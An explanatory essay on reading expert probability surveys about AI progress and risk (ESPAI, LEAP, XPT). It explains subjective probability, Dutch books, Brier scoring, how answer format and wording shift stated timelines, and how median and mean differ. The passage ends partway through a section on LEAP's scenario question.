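# Expert probability surveys on AI progress: how to read stated beliefs that are not measured frequencies

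## What a stated probability means

The organisers of an expert probability survey on artificial intelligence ask people who know the field how likely a future development is, or by what year they expect it, and condense the answers into a few numbers. In October 2023, for example, 2,778 researchers answered a questionnaire from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that their combined answers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047. That figure is a summary of opinions, though it looks like the statistics that engineers and insurers use. Grace and her colleagues call the answers educated guesses, made by people who are experts in AI research but not in forecasting it.

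A frequency is the share of cases in which a kind of event occurred, found by counting. If 200 of 10,000 bearings break within a year of use, the failure rate is 2%, and anyone who doubts it can count again. A degree of belief, or subjective probability, is how confident a person is that something will happen, stated as a number between 0 and 1. Human-level AI will arrive once or not at all, so there are no repeated cases to count, and a stated 50% probability of its arrival can therefore only be a degree of belief. Obtaining that number requires elicitation, a procedure for getting a person to state a belief as a number, which the bearing test does not involve.

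### The surveys and their milestones

Most of the figures in circulation come from a few projects. AI Impacts runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), and its methodology *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, described in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers wrote to people who had published the year before in six leading AI conferences and journals. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers the latest round, which had 1,580 respondents from December 2024 but published its results only in September 2026. The 50% year had moved from 2047 to 2042. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has repeatedly questioned the same panel since 2025. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers,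 economists and superforecasters, who are people selected for an exceptional record in short-range forecasting. FRI also ran the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which compared the forecasts of 88 superforecasters with those of 59 specialists in AI, nuclear and biological risk and 15 generalists on threats to human survival.

ESPAI has two milestones for human-level AI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work where being human is essential, such as sitting on a jury, and both concern feasibility, not adoption. The two milestones seem nearly equivalent, but respondents expect FAOL decades later than HLMI.

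### Counting, and events that happen once

Some theorists of probability hold that a number not based on a count isn't a probability. In 1876, the English logician John Venn considered the proportion of male and female births and concluded that the probability simply was the proportion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains that this frequency view is attractive because we can find the number by looking, but that it has trouble with events that happen once or never. On this view, a coin tossed only once has a probability of heads of either 0% or 100%, even if it is fair, and a coin that is never tossed has no probability of heads. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case, and it applies clearly to the arrival of human-level AI.

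Richard von Mises tried to repair the view by replacing the finite count with a limit. He imagined an infinite sequence of trials, which he called a collective, in which the share of heads settles toward a fixed value. The share must also settle toward that value in any infinite subsequence that an observer picks out by a rule using only the earlier results. This second condition rules out sequences with a pattern that a gambler could exploit. If both conditions hold, the fixed value is the probability of heads. This definition gives no probability to single events, and von Mises wrote that the probability of death of one particular person "has no meaning at all for us". By that standard, "a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047" is also meaningless, so it cannot be too high or too low.

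Von Mises's position rules out more than the AI surveys. He defines probability only for collectives, which are infinite, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the phrase "probability of death" is as meaningless for a million or a billion people as it is for one. A reader who rejects the survey figure on these grounds would also have to reject an actuary's tables.

### Betting prices and coherence

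Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defined probability as a person's degree of belief and used bets to measure it. For example, a ticket might pay $100 if high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists by 2040 and nothing otherwise. If a person would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for $30, her degree of belief in HLMI by 2040 is 30%.

Measuring belief by betting prices has known faults. Some people refuse to bet, and others would buy a bet at $20 but sell it only at $40, so they have no single price. The prize can also become worthless if the event being bet on happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man who placed a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Bets on human extinction from AI have the same problem, since nobody would be alive to collect. The usual response is to ask what price a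 person considers fair, whether or not they would make the bet.

Treating probabilities as betting prices can reveal that a set of beliefs is inconsistent before any outcome is known. Suppose a respondent gives a 30% chance that HLMI arrives by 2040, 30% that it arrives between 2041 and 2060, and 45% that it arrives by 2060. The third event is the first two combined, so its probability should be 60%. At prices she called fair, a bettor could sell her a $100 ticket on each of the two shorter periods for $30 apiece, and buy from her a $100 ticket on the whole period for $45. She would then lose $15 whether or not HLMI arrived by 2060, because she would owe the bettor any $100 she won.

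| | HLMI by 2040 | HLMI 2041–2060 | No HLMI by 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She pays for two tickets | −$60 | −$60 | −$60 |
| She receives for the ticket she sells | +$45 | +$45 | +$45 |
| Her own tickets pay her | +$100 | +$100 | $0 |
| The ticket she sold costs her | −$100 | −$100 | $0 |
| Result | −$15 | −$15 | −$15 |

She loses $15 whatever happens with AI. A set of bets with this property is called a Dutch book, and Ramsey saw that anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability is vulnerable to one. John Kemeny proved the converse in 1955, that nobody can construct a Dutch book against someone whose beliefs obey the rules. Such beliefs are called coherent. The respondent can make her beliefs coherent by raising the 45% to 60%, cutting the other two figures, or doing a little of both, but the argument gives no reason to prefer one of these changes over the others.

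### Coherent and still wrong

Degrees of belief can be coherent without being accurate, roughly as a set of statements can be consistent but false. One respondent might give HLMI by 2060 a 1% chance and its absence 99%, while another gives 99% and 1%. Both are coherent, so no bettor could make a sure profit from either. A view that demands only coherence lacks what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "an analogue of truth".

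Superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT disagreed in this way about the chance that AI will have driven humanity extinct by 2100. According to Grace and colleagues, the median was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, which is about eight times higher. The rules of probability can't show which group is closer to the truth.

A belief about a single case can be based on a measured frequency when one exists. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the standard medical example. A disease affects 0.1% of the population, and a test comes up positive ten times as often for people who have it as for people who do not. Before the test, a person with no other information should assign a probability of 0.1% to being ill, or odds of 1 to 999. A positive result multiplies the odds by ten, to 10 to 999, or just under 1%. Her belief is about her own health, but it starts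 from a frequency that epidemiologists measured. A forecaster of HLMI can revise a belief on new evidence in the same way, but has no measured frequency to start from.

### One event, many classes

If high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has no frequency of its own, a forecaster might start from the frequency of similar events. But every event resembles others in many respects, and the frequency can depend on which resemblance she uses. This is the reference-class problem. A man who wants to know his chance of reaching 80 may be both a non-smoker and a philosophy professor, and the share who live to 80 probably differs among men, non-smokers and philosophy professors. HLMI likewise belongs to several classes: technologies that well-funded laboratories have set out to build, milestones that AI researchers have predicted in the past, and events that would upend the whole labour market at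 once, which has few or no members. If, say, 60% of the first class came about within thirty years and 30% of the second, the forecaster's starting point would double or halve depending on which class she chose, and counting more cases would not settle which class is the right one.

The results of formal models of AI timelines also depend on what the models compare AI with. Among the models Grace and colleagues list, one built on comparisons with biological computation gave a median year of 2052, and one based on emulating whole brains gave 2064. Others had medians beyond 2100, and one beyond 3000.

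Treating a stated probability as a belief does not remove the reference class problem. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023), part of a debate among philosophers of science, argues that the real problem is deciding which objective considerations ought to constrain a person's belief, and that this problem is the same under either view of probability. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but they cannot solve it for an individual case. The tools can therefore help a health insurer with a million customers, but anyone predicting when human-level AI will arrive is dealing with an individual case.

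### Where beliefs meet outcomes

Ramsey proposed a standard for degrees of belief beyond coherence. If a person habitually concludes that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow, he argued, their confidence should equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are in fact unwholesome. This agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes is now called calibration. When a calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. The events can be unrelated, because the frequency is counted across all the forecasts to which she gave the same probability.

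Calibration alone is a weak test. Suppose that 50 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who said 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which events are more likely. A better-informed forecaster said 80% for half of the events, of which 40 happened, and 20% for the rest, of which 10 did. She is also calibrated, and her forecasts are far more useful. The Brier score captures this difference. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.25 and the second 0.16.

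The square is there for a reason. Let a forecaster's true belief be *q* and the number she states *p*. By her own lights the event happens with probability *q*, which would cost her (1−*p*)², and fails to happen with probability 1−*q*, which would cost her *p*². The score she expects is therefore

*q*(1−*p*)² + (1−*q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p*−*q*)² + *q*(1−*q*).

If a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* and states *p*, her expected penalty under squared-error scoring is (*p*−*q*)² + *q*(1−*q*). The last term depends only on how unsure she is, so she can't change it by stating a different number. The first term is smallest, at zero, when *p* = *q*, so she does best by stating what she believes. If she believes 30%, she expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 30% and 0.25 for saying 50% or 10%. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between forecast and outcome,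 she would expect 0.42 for saying 30% and only 0.30 for saying 0%, which would give her a reason to exaggerate.

The score also provides a second argument for coherence, one that doesn't involve betting. The respondent who answered 30%, 30% and 45% could have said 25%, 25% and 50%, where the first two add up to the third. Her total squared error would then have been lower in every case. If HLMI arrives by 2060, in either period, the total falls from 0.8825 to 0.875. If it does not, the total falls from 0.3825 to 0.375. De Finetti proved a theorem of this kind, and the philosopher James M. Joyce extended it in 1998 to a wide family of accuracy measures.

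A forecast can't be scored until its question has an answer. One LEAP question asked whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter only 30%. If the event happens, a forecast of 81% will have a Brier score of about 0.04 and one of 30% will score 0.49. If it doesn't, they will score 0.66 and 0.09. The ESPAI headline forecast, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, is much less useful for such a test because it will score 0.25 whether or not HLMI exists by then. The available evidence on the accuracy of AI experts comes from larger sets of shorter-term questions. AI Impacts offered the 2023 respondents $50 for taking part and did not reward them according to a Brier score, so the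 survey depends on their willingness to say what they think.

### Reading a cumulative curve

"50% by 2047" is one point on a cumulative curve, which gives the probability that the event will have happened by each year. The curve can never fall, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. In ESPAI, half of the respondents asked about HLMI gave the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. The organisers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

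According to AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the averaged curve for HLMI in the 2023 survey reaches 10% in 2027, 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. Subtracting one point from another gives the probability that HLMI arrives between those years. The curve gives a 30% chance of arrival in the sixteen years from 2031 to 2047, and another 30% over the following sixty-three years. The remaining 20% covers arrival after 2110 and the possibility that HLMI never arrives. The 50% point means that the curve gives even odds of HLMI arriving by 2047, not that the researchers expect it in that year. Similarly, if HLMI has not arrived by the end of 2027, that would be little evidence against the forecast, which gave that outcome a 90% chance.

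The curves also depend on conditions, which headlines tend to omit. ESPAI respondents were told to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, so the 2047 figure doesn't account for a war or a collapse that halts research. LEAP's often-repeated median year of 2050 depends on a stronger condition, that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert gave this an 80% chance. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Multiplying the two medians gives about a 40% chance by 2050, though this is rough because the medians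 need not belong to the same person. Without the condition, the chance must reach 50% later than 2050. It is therefore a mistake to compare LEAP's 2050 with ESPAI's 2047 as though the two surveys nearly agreed.

### Three figures from one question

The ESPAI question on how advanced AI will turn out causes the most confusion. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023, 2,704 people answered. Three numbers about the worst outcome were then quoted: 5%, 9% and 38%.

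The median probability, the middle answer when all the answers are ranked, was 5%. The mean, or average, was 9%. Of the respondents, 38% gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 10%.

A made-up example with ten respondents shows the same pattern. Their answers are 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 15 and 42%. The median is 5%, the mean is 9%, and four of the ten answers are 10% or higher. If the most worried respondent lowered their answer from 42% to 12%, the mean would drop to 6%, but the median and the share of answers at 10% or higher would not change.

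Of the three figures, only the 38% comes from counting cases. It is a share of respondents, and it includes people who answered 10% and so think a catastrophe of this kind unlikely. It is therefore neither the probability of a catastrophe nor the share of researchers who expect one. The 5% and the 9% summarise degrees of belief. They could be frequencies of catastrophe only if someone had observed a number of worlds that built HLMI and counted those that ended badly, and no such world has been observed. Portfolio likewise warns that the figures from the newest round are expert estimates of an unprecedented risk, not calculations from measurable frequencies. That round included a more direct question about extinction or permanent loss of human power, which drew a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Whether numbers of this kind should guide policy is a separate dispute.

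The median and the mean summarize stated beliefs differently. Each respondent's five probabilities had to add up to 100%, and so do the five means (23%, 29%, 21%, 18% and 9%). The five medians (10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%) add up to only 75%. No respondent could have given those five answers, and anyone who posted them as betting prices would be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees them a loss. "The median researcher" is the middle person on one outcome at a time, and may be a different person on each. The median and the mean can also change differently over time. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the share of respondents who gave the fifth outcome a probability of 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%, where it had been since 2016.

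## How wording and answer format change the number

Most AI researchers do not have a probability for HLMI ready when surveyed. Grace and colleagues report that only 7.6% of the 2023 ESPAI respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines will arrive. The questionnaire takes about 15 minutes, and the average respondent answered six or seven questions about the timing of milestones, each requiring three numbers. Even if respondents had answered nothing else, they would have had less than a minute per number.

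### Rounding, "fifty-fifty" and narrow ranges

Respondents who have only an impression, such as "not soon, but probably in my lifetime", have to turn it into a figure, and most choose a round one. AI Impacts published the 15th percentile, median and 85th percentile of the raw answers to each of the six HLMI timing questions from 2023. Fifteen of those 18 figures are multiples of five.

Rounding can distort a median much more than an average over thousands of answers, where upward and downward errors largely cancel. In 2023 the organisers asked for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and they varied the wording between respondents. Among those asked about "future AI advances" in general, 47% answered 10% or more and the median was 5%. Among those asked about "human inability to control" AI, 51% answered 10% or more and the median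 was 10%. The median doubled even though the share answering 10% or more differed by only four percentage points. At most 3% of the people who got the general version can have picked anything between 5% and 10%, so a small shift in answers is enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

The two medians are also the wrong way round. Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined.

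The latest ESPAI round needs the same caution. Portfolio reports that 51% of researchers gave 10% or more across all three versions of the question, compared with about 47% calculated from the 2023 figures. The median on the general version alone was 10%, which makes concern appear to have doubled since 2023.

Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that many people who write 50 mean "fifty-fifty" in the sense of "I have no idea". Such answers are more common when people fill in an empty box than when they mark a printed scale from 0 to 100. ESPAI respondents type their numbers into text fields, and their median probability of HLMI within 40 years was exactly 50%. A researcher with no opinion would write the same number as one who thinks HLMI is as likely as not by then.

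People also state ranges that are too narrow. In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that should contain the true values of unfamiliar quantities 98% of the time. More than 40% of the ranges missed the true value. Half of the ESPAI respondents give a similar range when they name the years for a 10% and a 90% chance of HLMI. The median answers were 5 and 50 years, and if AI researchers resemble Alpert and Raiffa's participants, that range is too narrow.

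In *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin found that overconfidence nearly vanished when they gave people a range and asked how likely it was to contain the answer. The other half of the ESPAI sample has a similar task, because they are given a number of years and asked for a probability. The same beliefs could therefore produce a flatter curve in this half of the survey than in the half asked for years.

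### Asking for a year or for a probability

ESPAI tests the effect of question format by randomly assigning each respondent, with equal chances, to fixed-years questions, which ask for probabilities, or fixed-probabilities questions, which ask for years. Each person keeps the same format throughout. In 2023, the group asked for probabilities reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 34 years (2057), and the group asked for years reached it after 17 (2040). Because assignment was random, the two groups should have held much the same views, and the wording is the only systematic difference between them. The published 2047 estimate combines both sets of answers.

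The 17-year gap between the two formats is larger than the 13-year shift in the HLMI forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. That shift is still real, because the organisers used the same two formats both times. Even the 2023 forecast from the later-leaning format, 34 years, is shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

The raw medians, before any curve fitting, show the same conflict.

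| Milestone | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 for FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10%, 30% and 50% |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0%, 2% and 10% |

Respondents who were asked how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to become 50% likely answered 20 years. Those who were asked for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years put it at 30% within 20 years, and reached 50% only at 40 years.

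The use of medians cannot explain this. Suppose every respondent had a complete cumulative probability curve in mind and read her answers off it. If the median year for a 50% chance is 20 years away, half of the respondents have curves that reach 50% by then, so the median probability at 20 years must also be 50%. Each respondent saw only one format, so the contradiction is between the answers of two random halves of one population.

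Answer format also changes forecasts about things less strange than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). When AI Impacts looked at answers about machines replacing retail salespeople, the median respondent who gave a probability put it at 50% by 2043. Among those who gave a year for the 50% point, only about 15% chose 2043 or later.

The habit of writing 50 for "don't know" could partly explain why fixed-years questions produce later dates. It should pull every probability toward 50%, making early dates look too likely and late dates too unlikely. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found this pattern when AI researchers and members of the public forecast the arrival of AI with subjective experience. In the curves fitted to the researchers' answers, the average chance by 2030 was 30% with fixed years and 15% with fixed probabilities. By 2060 the fixed-years figure was lower, at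 54% against 60%. The HLMI forecasts don't fit this pattern, because ESPAI respondents who supplied probabilities gave lower figures for early years as well as late ones, and a pull toward 50% would have raised the early figures.

Some respondents misread the fixed-years question. Grace and colleagues excluded 555 answers from 206 people in 2023 because the probabilities fell as the years went on, which is impossible for a cumulative curve. They excluded another 117 answers in which the three probabilities added up to 100%, from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere. These people had apparently divided 100% among separate periods. Someone who did the same but gave only rising figures, such as 10%, 30% and 60%, would have passed the filter. That person meant cumulative probabilities of 10%, 40% and 100%, so the recorded answers would put the milestone later than the person expected.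 The number of such answers that remain cannot be determined from the data.

The fixed-probabilities question may push in the opposite direction. Respondents asked how many years it will take for HLMI to become 90% likely could take the question as a hint that it will come. They could answer "never", which the organisers recorded as 100 million years. The mean answer for the 90% point was about 457,000 years, so fewer than one respondent in 200 can have answered "never". The rarity of that answer might reflect the wording or a sincere belief that HLMI will eventually arrive.

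These accounts don't provide a way to correct for the answer format, because the shift differs between HLMI and subjective experience, and the survey gives no evidence that one format is more accurate. For a date based on the 2023 HLMI answers, "2040 or 2057, depending on the question" is better than 2047 alone.

### Every task and every occupation

The choice between HLMI and FAOL matters far more. The combined forecast in the 2023 survey reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL, a gap of 69 years. The gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 in the 2022 survey. Portfolio gives 2042 and 2098 for the latest round, a gap of 56 years.

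The raw medians gave a 30% chance of HLMI within 20 years and a 2% chance of FAOL, although by definition FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. The two milestones should nearly coincide, because jobs such as surgery, selling and driving consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do every job. FAOL is if anything the easier milestone, because it requires only that suitable machines could be built. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a forum post reproducing the results, explains that AI Impacts put the HLMI question to some participants and the FAOL question to others. Again, the gap doesn't mean that any individual gave contradictory answers.

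One explanation for the gap is framing alone. "Task" suggests something bounded, such as translating a page or proving a theorem, while "occupation" suggests someone like a surgeon, who has patients and colleagues and must answer for mistakes. But some respondents may sincerely think that a job is more than its tasks. For them the two questions concern different events, so part of the gap reflects their opinion about work.

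The questions asked before the FAOL question may also have affected the answers. Each respondent first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automatable and estimated a date for it. A respondent who had just said that priests would be automatable in 90 years could hardly say that all occupations would be automatable in 30. The HLMI respondents were not prompted to look for the hardest task, which would make their dates too early and the FAOL dates better considered. But searching for the hardest case might also make respondents focus too much on one odd exception. Everyone who answered the FAOL question went through the same sequence, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the sequence from that of the word "occupation".

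Grace and colleagues also note that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science. FAOL respondents could allow for wars and collapses, which would make their dates later. As a rough calculation, if the chance of HLMI within 20 years is 30% without a disruption, the risk of disruption could lower it to 2% only if the chance of avoiding one were about 2/30, or 7%. Respondents would have to think a research-stopping catastrophe 93% likely within two decades. Medians from different groups do not combine exactly, but no reasonable adjustment would make this the main cause of the difference.

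Respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. The organisers then projected when each area would reach that level if progress continued at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This is weak support for the earlier date, because each projection covers only one research area, and the last area to reach human level will take longer than the typical one.

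Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the HLMI and FAOL forecasts differ, and Portfolio says the cause is also unknown for the latest round. People who don't read the research papers can easily miss the gap, because AI Impacts found that other writers have reported the HLMI curve far more widely than the FAOL curve, although the published papers gave both equal prominence.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

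The most extreme wording effect comes from a side experiment to the XPT. Ezra Karger and colleagues, the tournament's organisers, asked college graduates who were neither AI experts nor superforecasters about existential risk from AI. The median answer was 5% when respondents had to give a percentage. In another version, respondents first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then completed the phrase "1 in X". The median in that version was about 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

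The experiment changed both the examples and the answer format, so it cannot show which of them mattered, and either could have. A person who has just read that the risk from lightning is 1 in 300,000 may look for a number of similar size. To express 5% on that form, she would have to write "1 in 20", and 20 looks tiny beside 300,000. The percentage form can push estimates up instead, because its smallest whole number above zero is 1%, which is already 3,000 times the risk from lightning.

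The usual median among AI researchers is also 5%, which raises the suspicion that they too might really mean something much smaller. Grace responds to this in AI Impacts' methodology *FAQ*. She argues that a researcher whose real estimate was 0.0001% would write 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see why he would write 5. If 5% really meant something below 1%, the many answers of 10% and 50% would need a similar translation, which seems strange. She adds that she knows of only one observation of the effect, and that even if it proved common, the smaller numbers would not automatically be better. Respondents who have thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also give similar or somewhat higher figures than those who haven't.

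Her argument about rounding doesn't hold up, because it would apply equally to the college graduates. They had the same choice of 0, 1 or 5, and their median was 5%, yet the graduates who had to complete "1 in X" gave far lower figures.

Researchers could answer 5% without firmly believing it, for the same reasons other people do. The comparison with people who have thought more about the subject is better evidence, but worried people probably think about AI risk more, so the extra thought may not explain their higher estimates.

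The XPT is a better test because its participants worked from June to October 2022 on dozens of questions about nuclear, biological and AI risks, which gave them ample exposure to small probabilities. Even so, the AI experts' 3% for extinction from AI and the superforecasters' 0.38% are both thousands of times higher than 1 in 15 million. So Grace is probably right that the researchers who gave the 5% figure don't actually believe the risk is one in a million. We don't know whether their figure would stay within a factor of ten of 5% if the answer format changed. ESPAI could test this by randomly splitting its sample into four equal groups, two answering in percentages and two in "1 in X", with one group in each pair seeing the examples.

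### Slower ways of asking

Engineers and ecologists who need probabilities from experts often use longer procedures. In Roger Cooke's method for risk analysis, experts give a median and a range for each unknown quantity. They do the same for test questions whose answers the analyst already knows, and their performance on these determines how much weight each expert gets. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a trained facilitator works with a small group of experts, who practise, review a summary of the evidence and write down their judgements privately. They then discuss their differences and try to agree on what an impartial observer of the discussion would believe. Under the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), each expert gives a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess, then says how confident she is that the range contains the true value. After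 the group discusses everyone's anonymous answers, she makes a second private estimate.

ESPAI has no equivalent stage for the individual respondent. Its organisers tested the questions beforehand on people who talked aloud as they answered, which helps to catch bad questions. A facilitator could also catch bad answers, such as three probabilities that added up to 100, and could ask an expert who gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years and FAOL 2% which figure he wanted to change. But a facilitator cannot hold such conversations with 2,778 people, so this approach requires a smaller sample.

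In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a review of 13 Delphi studies on AI futures from 2014 to 2024. A larger Delphi study followed in late 2025, when a team from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland took 272 experts through three rounds on 24 kinds of AI risk. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030.

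Wording still matters after revision. The study's definition of a catastrophe includes financial losses above $100 billion (GlobeNewswire, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI*, 2026), and a 10% chance of that is a very different claim from a 10% chance of human extinction. The answer scale may matter too. The experts spread their probability over five levels of severity, and someone with no opinion who spread it evenly would put 20% on the top level, well above the 10% mark. In ESPAI's 2023 survey, though, a five-way split did not visibly inflate the answers. On the question with five outcomes, 38% of respondents put at least 10% on the worst one, compared with 41% to 51% on the direct questions about extinction.

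Months of discussion can clear up misunderstandings without producing agreement. At the end of the XPT, the median domain expert put the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

### Noisy beliefs, or beliefs made up when asked

Framing effects this large may mean that researchers hold fairly definite beliefs about HLMI but report them badly, or that they have no such beliefs until asked and then form them from whatever comes to mind, including the question's wording.

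Random reporting errors cannot fully explain the difference between the formats. There were 1,714 usable HLMI answers, so each format had several hundred, enough for errors in both directions to have largely cancelled out. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. If respondents had definite beliefs, at least one format must have distorted their answers in the same direction each time.

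Few respondents had thought hard about timing, which suggests that many formed their beliefs while answering. Such beliefs can be arbitrary in level but sensible in ranking, as Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed in *"Coherent Arbitrariness"* (2003). They asked students whether they would pay a price taken from the last digits of their social security numbers for various goods, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with high digits offered more, yet nearly everyone offered more for the better of two similar products.

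In ESPAI, the 50% date for HLMI depends heavily on the answer format. But the date moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, and Grace and colleagues found the same shift when they separately tested the respondents who named years. A change between rounds that used the same questions is therefore more reliable than any single date.

Asking the same researchers in both formats, some weeks apart, would help distinguish the two readings. Those with a definite belief should notice that their answers conflict and return to one figure, while those who formed the belief on the spot would have little reason to prefer either. ESPAI keeps each respondent on one format to avoid confusion, so its data cannot show which reading is right.

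## Questions about what other experts will say

ESPAI respondents lose nothing by giving a careless number, whereas LEAP's organisers try to reward care. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that FRI pays experts $2,000 for a year of surveys and adds prizes for accuracy. These prizes reward honest answers if the scoring rule is suitable, as the Brier score is.

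Awarding a prize for accuracy requires an outcome to check forecasts against. Forecasts of how much of America's electricity AI will use in 2030 can be checked in 2031 by looking up the figure. But people who watched the same events may still disagree about whether AI progress up to 2030 was "rapid", and a forecaster who gives a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the 2080s will probably not live to receive the prize. Some of the questions that readers of these surveys care about most have one of these two problems.

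### Scoring forecasts against opinions

The usual way around both problems is to score forecasts against people's opinions of the event instead of the event itself. Organisers can ask forecasters what a panel of experts will later conclude, and pay them according to the panel's conclusion. To avoid the wait, they can use reciprocal scoring, asking each forecaster to predict how other forecasters will answer the same question and paying her for coming close. Connacher Murphy, the lead author of the LEAP report, defended such methods in a reply to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025), citing work by Witkowski and colleagues (2017) and Karger and colleagues (2021). Murphy calls the general idea intersubjective resolution and says that it relies on the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of many people's combined judgement to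 be more accurate than most of the individual judgements.

Suppose two groups of forecasters who can't talk to each other estimate the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100. Each forecaster's penalty is the squared distance between her answer and the other group's median. If she thinks the others have the same evidence and will reason about as well as she does, her own conclusion is her best guess at theirs, so she has a reason to estimate the chance carefully.

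If she has unpublished test results that raise her own estimate to 40%, but expects the other group to settle on 15%, she expects a penalty of 0.0625 for answering 40% and none for answering 15%. She therefore does best by hiding the information the organisers most want. The same applies if she has no unpublished evidence but thinks the others share a bias. And if everyone remembers a median of 5% from an earlier survey and expects everyone else to remember it, they can all write 5% without further thought and score perfectly, whatever the real risk.

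Copying other experts works less well when a panel judges the question years later, because the panelists will have seen what happened. A forecaster would gain nothing by predicting that they will deny something obvious. But where the outcome is open to interpretation, forecasters still have an incentive to conform. A forecaster who expects rapid progress, but also expects the panelists to refuse to call it rapid, does best by predicting that they will refuse.

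### The 23% chance that wasn't one

In the first wave of LEAP, in summer 2025, FRI described three ways AI capabilities might develop by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures on its own. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a useful assistant that rarely solves hard problems in a new way. The "moderate" scenario is between these two.

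FRI then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching" the general level of AI progress. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose rapid and 28% would choose slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. The median answer for rapid was 20%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 10% to 30%.

When FRI released the results on 10 November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the world most closely resembling the rapid scenario. They compared this with the predictions of AI company leaders, who expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. In a footnote, they described the question as asking for the probability that LEAP panelists would choose each scenario. Both descriptions were wrong, because FRI had asked for a share of votes, not a probability.

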